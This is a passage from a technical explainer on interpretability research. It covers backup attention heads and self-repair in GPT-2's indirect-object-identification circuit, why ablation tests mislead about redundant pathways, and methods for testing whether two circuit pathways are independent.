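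This proof doesn't cover scores that relate one head to another. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely their output size tracked that of the name movers in the intact model, and this ranking did nearly as well as conditional co-ablation. Real backups are also not completely dormant.

### How well the search works

Gong and colleagues measured success by ROC-AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941, while the best standard attribution method on the intact model, which uses gradients, scored 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect size after removing the name movers, without subtracting their effect before the removal, scored 0.758. Applying the same before-and-after subtraction to the gradient method raised its score to 0.938, so most of the improvement comes from comparing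 the model before and after the removal.

They also checked whether disrupting any three heads would have had the same effect. From 5,000 random sets of three, they kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to task performance and overall change in the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the score was about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

Even so, only four of the method's top eight heads were among the eight documented backups. Some agreement was likely anyway, because Wang and colleagues had found those backups by ablating the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list from the intact model alone, with five heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, against 0.444 for ablating heads one at a time.

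Freezing the normalisation at its intact values raised the original score from 0.941 to 0.983. Rescaling therefore isn't what makes the backups stand out.

Gong and colleagues also tested completeness, which requires a circuit to respond to damage as the full model does. They removed the name movers from both and compared the drops in logit difference. The gap between the drops, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups, 0.24 after adding the eight heads with the most growth, and 0.50 after adding eight random heads. The documented circuit had a gap of 0.30. Adding the eight heads with the largest effects after removal gave a gap of 0.18, although only one of them was a documented backup. A small gap shows that the circuit's response is about the right size, but a circuit with the wrong heads can also have a small gap.

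The evidence from other models is weaker. In eight models from six families, Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads (the primary set) together with the ten heads that grew the most. This did 1.9 to 22 times as much damage as ablating the primary set with ten random heads instead. But choosing the ten heads by the best gradient score from the intact model worked about as well on average (6.9 times, against 6.7 for growth), so growth didn't have the large advantage it had in IOI.

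The researchers also measured repair directly. They removed a primary set, held each head at its normal output, and recorded the further loss. In GPT-2 small, growth correlated positively with this loss in 11 of 12 combinations of primary set and prompt format, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Some of the backups don't respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the eight labelled heads don't all behave like backups. Heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 have about the same effect with or without the name movers, with an interaction of at most 0.02 in magnitude. Others respond when the name movers are removed. Ablating head 10.2 lowers the logit difference by 0.05 in the intact model and by 0.31 after the removal. Head 11.2 itself changes from lowering the logit difference by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24.

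This is partly because of how Wang and colleagues selected the eight heads. They disabled the name movers, then chose heads whose direct effect was above a threshold, and a head can pass that test without having changed. Heads 9.0 and 9.7, for example, can't have changed, because no name mover is in an earlier layer.

Denoising each of the three unresponsive heads has a larger effect than noising it, so these heads do overlap with something, but not with the group of three name movers. Gong and colleagues measured a large rise in the backups' direct contribution, but this is a total for all eight heads, so a few of them could account for most of it.

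### Opposite errors in the two tests

Compensation makes a pathway look less important in a knock-out test and more important in a keep-only test. The IOI figures show both errors if we treat the name movers and the backups as two pathways and leave the rest of the model intact. The logit difference is 2.57 with both, 2.27 with only the name movers, 2.29 with only the backups and 1.27 with neither, so the total effect of the two pathways is 1.30.

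| Pathway | Recovery when kept alone | Loss when knocked out |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 77% | 22% |
| Backups | 78% | 23% |
| Sum | 155% | 45% |

The results show the pattern of an imperfect OR gate. The knock-out tests suggest that more than half of the effect comes from neither pathway, but in the keep-only tests each pathway seems to produce most of it.

A full keep-only test also ablates everything outside the two pathways, so no outside component can compensate. But the kept heads can still change their output in response to the ablation. With the name movers ablated, the backups contribute about three times as much directly as in the intact model. Keeping only a backup pathway therefore shows what it can do without the name movers, which overstates what it does on a normal run.

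The name movers and their backups act like an OR gate, so a circuit can leave out the backups and still do well in a keep-only test. Researchers see the omission only when they also remove the name movers from the circuit.

One remedy is to hold all later components at their normal values during a knock-out so that none can compensate. This measures the pathway's direct effect, but it also excludes the effects the pathway normally has through later components, so it would badly underestimate the contribution of an induction or S-inhibition head.

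### Is a backup part of the mechanism?

McGrath and colleagues note that the ability to survive ablation looks like a waste of parameters, because nobody ablates a model in ordinary use. They speculate that training itself might sometimes break components, which would reward robustness. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some apparent repair may instead be an accident of how the model reacts to the unnatural state ablation creates. Rescaling is a clear example, because it isn't specific to the missing head.

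*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that compensation is a normal response that ablation makes visible. In its true-or-false task, one or two neurons carry just over half of the model's preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons gradually from their normal values to their values for the opposite verdict. The contributions of later components changed roughly in a straight line, and lines fitted at three levels predicted the levels in between fairly well. If these components switched on only after a failure, their contributions should have stayed flat and then risen. Of the 81 later neurons and other small units tested, 52 compensated for the weakened signal and 16 weakened along with it.

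In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven compensated. Gong and colleagues' measurements also fit this. When they reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%, the size of the backups' outputs rose in nearly equal steps, to 15% above normal. These are averages over eight heads, though, so the smooth rise could also come from heads that switch on abruptly at different points.

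In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that even without ablation, each layer in five of seven model families tends to reverse part of what the previous layer just added, and reverses more when the previous layer's output is stronger. Removing the earlier layer would also remove this reversal, which would look like repair. But GPT-2 is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern can't explain the IOI backups.

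The evidence that those backups have a real function is fairly strong. Rushing and Nanda observed them copying names on ordinary text in the intact model. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers read, the backups copied names as well. Gong and colleagues found that even on normal IOI prompts, the backups attend to the right name nearly six times as strongly as other heads do. The effect also does not depend on replacing outputs with zeros. Conditional co-ablation identified the backups slightly better when it used averages or values from other prompts, and *ObserverBench* (2026) reproduced the backup behaviour with mean ablation.

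These heads may be name movers that do more on other prompts, rather than backups that exist to step in after a failure. Rushing and Nanda suggest that each layer refines an estimate held in the current state, so a later head contributes less once an earlier one has copied the name, and more if the earlier head is ablated. This can't fully explain how models work, because they didn't seem to compensate in the same way for losing previous-token or induction heads.

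Whether to include a backup in the circuit depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. Head 10.2 contributes little to the intact model's answer on IOI prompts, so an account of how the model normally produces that answer could leave it out, but an account used to predict the effects of disabling or editing the name movers has to include it. There would be a stronger case for treating head 10.2 as part of the normal mechanism if researchers found IOI prompts on which, without any intervention, the name movers are weak and head 10.2 supplies the name.

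## Can ablation show that two pathways are independent?

The name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit are not independent, even though they share no heads and each group keeps more than three quarters of their joint effect when the other is missing. Their interaction is −0.72 logits, more than half the size of that joint effect, because each group matters much more without the other. One clear interaction like this is enough to rule out independence. Showing that two pathways *are* independent is harder, partly because the word has several meanings that call for different tests.

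### Four meanings of independence

Calling two pathways independent could mean that:

- they share no components;
- their average interaction is zero;
- each has the same effect on every prompt, whatever state the other is in; or
- researchers can remove either one without harming the other's function.

None of the first three guarantees the next.

Pathways with no shared components can still interact. For example, the query and key pathways of an induction head may run through different heads and still be useless without each other. Sharing a component doesn't always cause an interaction either, because the effects of two pathways through the same linear component add.

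An average interaction of zero can hide strong interactions on individual prompts. Suppose two pathways act like an AND gate on half of the prompts and like an OR gate on the other half:

| Prompts | Neither kept | Only A kept | Only B kept | Both kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND half | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| OR half | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Average | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The two pathways are not additive on any prompt, even though they look additive on average, where each recovers 50% and the pair recovers 100%.

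Two pathways can also have fixed effects on the score and still not be separately removable. Suppose that A and B each raise "Mary" over "John" by 1 logit on every prompt, regardless of the other. B also adds 3 to the logit of "the", and A subtracts 3 from it. In the intact model these changes to "the" cancel, and the model answers "Mary". Without A, "the" may outrank both names, so B no longer leads to the right answer. The logit difference does not reflect this because it compares only the two names.

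### Two sufficient pathways are usually not independent

If each of two pathways recovers nearly all of the logit difference when it is the only one kept, they are acting like an OR gate, not independently. If each pathway had the same effect whatever the other's state, keeping both would recover nearly 200% of the logit difference.

The two tests show that each pathway can work while the other is ablated. To conclude that the pathways are independent, the researcher would also have to make three assumptions, each of which can be false: that a pathway that performs well on average works on each prompt, that the intact model relies on whatever is sufficient in a test, and that a pathway that works when the other is ablated contributes as much when the other is intact.

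A pathway can have an average recovery of 100% and still fall short on half of the prompts if it overshoots on the rest. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the score Wang and colleagues used for the IOI circuit allows this cancellation, and they recommend measures such as average KL divergence, where errors on different prompts can't offset each other. Even then, a small sample can miss rare prompts on which the pathway does badly.

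Sufficient pathways may also overlap, as in their example of a majority vote. Suppose five identical components vote on the answer, and ablating a component switches its vote to the wrong answer, as a counterfactual prompt with the answer reversed would. Any three normal votes are then enough, so keeping only components 1, 2 and 3 recovers the answer, and so does keeping only 3, 4 and 5. But any two majorities of the five share at least one component, so these pathways can't even be separate sets of components.

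If ablated components abstain instead, one normal vote is enough, so the same network contains five pathways that share nothing and each recover 100%. They still aren't independent, because a vote affects the outcome only when the other votes haven't already decided it. With either kind of ablation, removing one voter from the intact network doesn't change the outcome.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also describe a more realistic version, in which several heuristics that tend to agree feed into a function that levels off. Attention levels off in this way because an attention weight can't exceed 100%. Suppose a head chooses between the right token and one wrong token, and the logit difference is proportional to the weight on the right one. Two pathways each add 4 to the right token's attention score. How they appear to combine depends on how far ahead the wrong token starts:

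| Wrong token's lead | Weight with neither pathway | With one | With both | Recovery of one alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 99.97% | 96% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 13% |

Either pathway seems to be sufficient on its own for the easy prompts, but the hard prompts require both. Yet both pathways add exactly the same amount to the attention score on every prompt. Measuring logits instead of probabilities doesn't remove this mismatch, because the pathways' effect levels off inside the network.

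### A sufficient circuit that the model can do without

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) clearly showed that a sufficient circuit need not be the one the model relies on. The experiment used five pairs of IOI prompts in which the two people swap roles, so the right answer changes. For each pair, a denoising search through the 364 attention heads and MLPs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct chose up to six that could carry the answer from one prompt to the other.

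For the prompts about Anna and Mike, six heads recovered 100% of the difference between the two prompts' scores. Khemais then set the same six heads to zero on both prompts, and 76% of the difference remained.

These results couldn't both occur if the heads' effects simply added to those of the rest of the model, because removing heads that supply the whole difference would then leave none of it. Some other part of the model must be able to distinguish the prompts without these heads, through a parallel route, self-repair, or both. Setting heads to zero can also disturb later components, so another kind of ablation might give a figure above or below 76%.

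This was the most extreme of the five pairs. For the other four, between 17% and 40% of the difference remained. The searches also found different components for different names. Of the 18 heads and MLPs that appeared in any circuit, only one head appeared in all five.

Khemais also found that a prediction of a joint effect can be accurate by accident. In five small transformers trained on a lookup task, Khemais ablated 18 combinations of components from two or more layers and predicted each joint effect by adding up the components' contributions in the intact model. The predictions were off by a median of 0.30 logits. The interaction between layers had a median size of 0.59 logits, about twice as large, but errors in predicting the effect of each layer alone often offset part of it. For one combination of two heads, these single-layer errors came to 3.85 logits, while the final prediction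 was off by only 0.11. So components may interact strongly even when their separate contributions add up to the right total.

### When two pathways share an ancestor

Many pathways begin at the same component and then split. Suppose head W feeds a later head M and also writes directly to the output, and we want to measure only W's effect through M. We would have to pass W's normal value to M and its counterfactual value to the output.

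An experiment on people cannot give one variable different values on different routes. For example, a drug might change a patient's appetite, which affects blood sugar both directly and through weight. To isolate the route through weight, the same patient would need a changed appetite for that route and an unchanged appetite for the other. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) derives conditions on the causal graph that determine when experiments can identify the effect of a chosen route. A shared variable like appetite is called a recanting witness because needing a different value on each route is like a witness changing their testimony.

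Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that every component of a transformer is in this position, because the residual stream carries earlier values both into the component and around it.

Researchers who study networks have an advantage because they can edit internal values directly. They can run both prompts, store the value of W from each, and send a different one to each component that reads W. Path patching does this by copying the shared part of the graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that the result is exactly the path-specific effect as Judea Pearl defined it, so researchers don't have to estimate that effect from incomplete data.

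But the interaction remains. Suppose W outputs 3 on the normal prompt and 1 on the counterfactual prompt, M copies W, and the final output is M's value times the value W sends directly.

| Value from M | Value direct from W | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Restoring the route through M adds 2 if the direct route is counterfactual and 6 if it is normal. Both figures are exact, and there is no more reason to call one *the* effect of the route than the other. The difference of 4 is the interaction. It comes from how the network combines the two routes, so better access to the network can't remove it.

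### Statistical tests of a circuit

Some formal tests use the word "independence" for something else. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed three tests of whether a circuit has the properties that researchers would ideally want:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outscore each other. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
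- Independence: after they knock out the circuit, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge should change the circuit's score more than removing an edge from an irrelevant path usually does. To estimate the effect of irrelevant edges, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

They applied the tests to six published circuits.

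| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled with Tracr | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The independence test measures whether the rest of the model still carries information about the task. It can give the wrong answer in both directions when used to decide whether two pathways are independent of each other. If A and B form an AND gate and we treat A as the circuit, removing A leaves the output at 0 on every prompt. A constant is statistically independent of everything, so A passes even though B is useless without it. If A and B simply add, the model without A still has B's contribution, which is also part of the full model's score, so A will usually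 fail.

Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weak evidence, because it means only that the test didn't detect a problem. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests miss real problems. The equivalence test ignores the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass.

The minimality results matter for drawing pathways because an unnecessary edge can make two pathways appear to meet when nothing important passes between them. Shi and colleagues could remove about 50% of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the IOI circuit, with little effect on how well the circuit matched the model.

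### Four scores on a tiny network

A 2026 series of forum posts used four scores to compare candidate circuits in a network that computes XOR, whose output is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is so small that it's possible to test every subcircuit. Each score swaps values between a run on one input and a run on another:

| Score | What changes | A high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Put the subcircuit's normal values into a counterfactual run | The normal output returns |
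| Necessity | Put the subcircuit's counterfactual values into a normal run | The normal output disappears |
| Completeness | Put everything else's normal values into a counterfactual run | The normal output does not return |
| Independence | Put everything else's counterfactual values into a normal run | The normal output survives |

Several subcircuits had perfect scores for sufficiency, and several had perfect scores for necessity. Only one set of neurons scored highest for both completeness and independence. But those neurons can be connected in several ways, and every version had the same scores, so the four tests together didn't narrow the candidates to one circuit.

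The sufficiency test denoises the subcircuit, while the independence test is a keep-only test. Only the independence test makes the subcircuit's late neurons recompute their values, which probably explains why it separated the candidates better.

"Independence" here means that a subcircuit can work even when the rest of the network doesn't have its normal values. Either input of an OR gate would get a perfect score for independence, although the two inputs duplicate each other.

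### Can researchers remove one task's circuit and leave another's intact?

If two pathways serve different tasks, ablating one should hurt performance on its own task but not on the other. Li and Subramani tested this for six tasks, including addition, IOI and multiple-choice science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They ranked the components by importance on each of 1,000 prompts per task, and defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of that task's prompts. They then ablated each circuit and measured accuracy on 200 other prompts from each task.

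When the components were attention heads and whole MLPs, ablating a task's own circuit did little more damage than ablating another task's circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. When the components were single MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points, respectively.

The neuron circuits were less consistent, however. On a typical prompt, a task's circuit covered only about 4% of the important neurons, compared with 89% or 78% of the important heads and MLPs, depending on the search method. Ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

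The circuits made of heads and MLPs aren't specific because they share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLPs. The differences may also be small because ablating several MLPs at once can reduce accuracy on every task to nearly zero. To look for specific parts, Li and Subramani took pairs of tasks and ablated only the components that belonged to one circuit and not the other. This generally harmed other tasks at least as much as the task whose circuit contained the components. Addition was the exception. Ablating its components reduced its accuracy by 95%, while the other tasks lost 25% on average.

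Overlap between circuits also depends on how researchers find them. For the same task, the circuits from the two search methods shared only 23% of the components found in either. Two circuits from one of these methods shared 56%, even though they were for different tasks.

### Circuits that look different and do the same work

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't show that they work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* searched five Pythia models for sequence-copying circuits, using words at four levels of frequency, from rare to common, and a mixture of them. It repeated each search three times.

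Even when repeated searches used the same kind of words, the circuits they found shared only 38.5% to 79.5% of their edges on average, depending on the model. When the searches used different kinds of words, the overlap was 1 to 3 percentage points lower. This difference was small but statistically clear, so each kind of word might seem to have some edges of its own.

To test what these apparently specialised edges do, the researchers added the edges found with only one kind of word to the edges shared by all the conditions, and measured how much accuracy improved. The improvement on the other kinds of word was 81% to 97% as large as on the kind used to find the edges. So edges that appeared to be for rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

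The small remaining advantage for the original kind of word wasn't significant when the researchers switched to mean ablation. It nearly vanished under zero ablation, but three of the five models were then close to chance, so any advantage would have been hard to detect.

To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations had already shown that the rules relied on different groups of components. The method found differences in both the edges and their functions. This makes its failure to find different functions for rare and common words more convincing, at least for edges between whole components.

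Two pathways that share few edges might still be two samples from one redundant mechanism. Researchers can check this by testing each pathway on the prompts they used to find the other.

### A test for two pathways

Researchers who want to know whether pathways A and B are independent could proceed as follows:

1. Use one set of prompts to find the pathways and another to test them, with some sentence templates that appear only in the test set. Good results on familiar templates may not carry over to others.
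2. Define A and B as sets of edges or whole paths. If they share a component, give each path its own copy of it.
3. On every test prompt, do the four runs that measure an interaction, with the rest of the model intact. Calculate the interaction for each prompt as well as the average.
4. Do this with values from single counterfactual prompts and again with averages over many prompts. The normal run is the same in both cases, so this takes seven runs per prompt. Check that neither kind of replacement leaks the answer.
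5. Repeat the four runs for each kind of replacement with the rest of the model ablated, which takes another eight.
6. Replace B with random sets that match its number and type of components in each layer, and measure how strongly each set interacts with A.
7. Measure each pathway's own function while the other is ablated. For a pathway that directs attention, this might be the attention weight on the right token. For one that also serves another task, it might be accuracy on that task.

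Failing to find an interaction isn't evidence that it is zero, especially with few prompts. It's better to choose a tolerance in advance, such as 10% of the pathways' joint effect, and require the interaction's whole confidence interval to fall within it. For Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts were enough to measure the interaction between the IOI circuit and the other heads to within about 0.08 logits. Researchers should also report how many individual prompts show an interaction larger than the tolerance.

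The number of random sets matters too. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) grouped heads that tended to focus sharply on the same inputs, then ablated each group and five random sets of the same size. Ablating a group no different from the random sets would still have a one-in-six chance of doing the most damage. With 99 random sets, that chance falls to 1%.

Xu's results also show why activity alone can't establish that components work together. In OLMoE, one group of heads had a clear statistical connection, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. Heads can be active at the same time because they respond to the same earlier signal, even if they do nothing useful together. Xu also found that results can vary greatly between metrics. In Pythia 1B, the damage from ablating one group was about 2 standard deviations beyond the random sets when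 measured by loss, but more than 50 when measured by the correct token's logit. A standard deviation estimated from five random sets is unreliable, which is another reason to use more sets.

The possible outcomes support different conclusions:

| Outcome | What it supports |
|---|---|
| Each pathway alone recovers almost everything, and so does the pair | Either can stand in for the other on these prompts |
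| Neither alone recovers much, but the pair does | The pathways need each other |
| The average interaction is within the tolerance, but many prompts are not | The effects add on average, and different kinds of prompt may need separate tests |
| Nearly all test prompts are within the tolerance, for both replacements and both states of the rest of the model | The effects on this score are independent, for prompts like these |
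| The same, and each pathway's own function survives the other's removal | The pathways are also separately removable, for the functions tested |
| The two kinds of replacement disagree | Any conclusion applies to only one kind of ablation |
| The interaction is no stronger than with random sets | Nothing about the interaction is special to this pair |

Even zero interaction on every prompt shows independence only in the states that the researchers tested. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the strengths of pathways A and B, from 0 (ablated) to 1 (normal), and the score is *a* + 4*ab*(1 − *b*). Restoring A adds 1 whether B is ablated or normal, so the four runs show no interaction. But when B is at half strength, restoring A adds 2. Testing a few intermediate strengths would reveal this interaction, which matters to anyone who plans to weaken a pathway instead of removing it.
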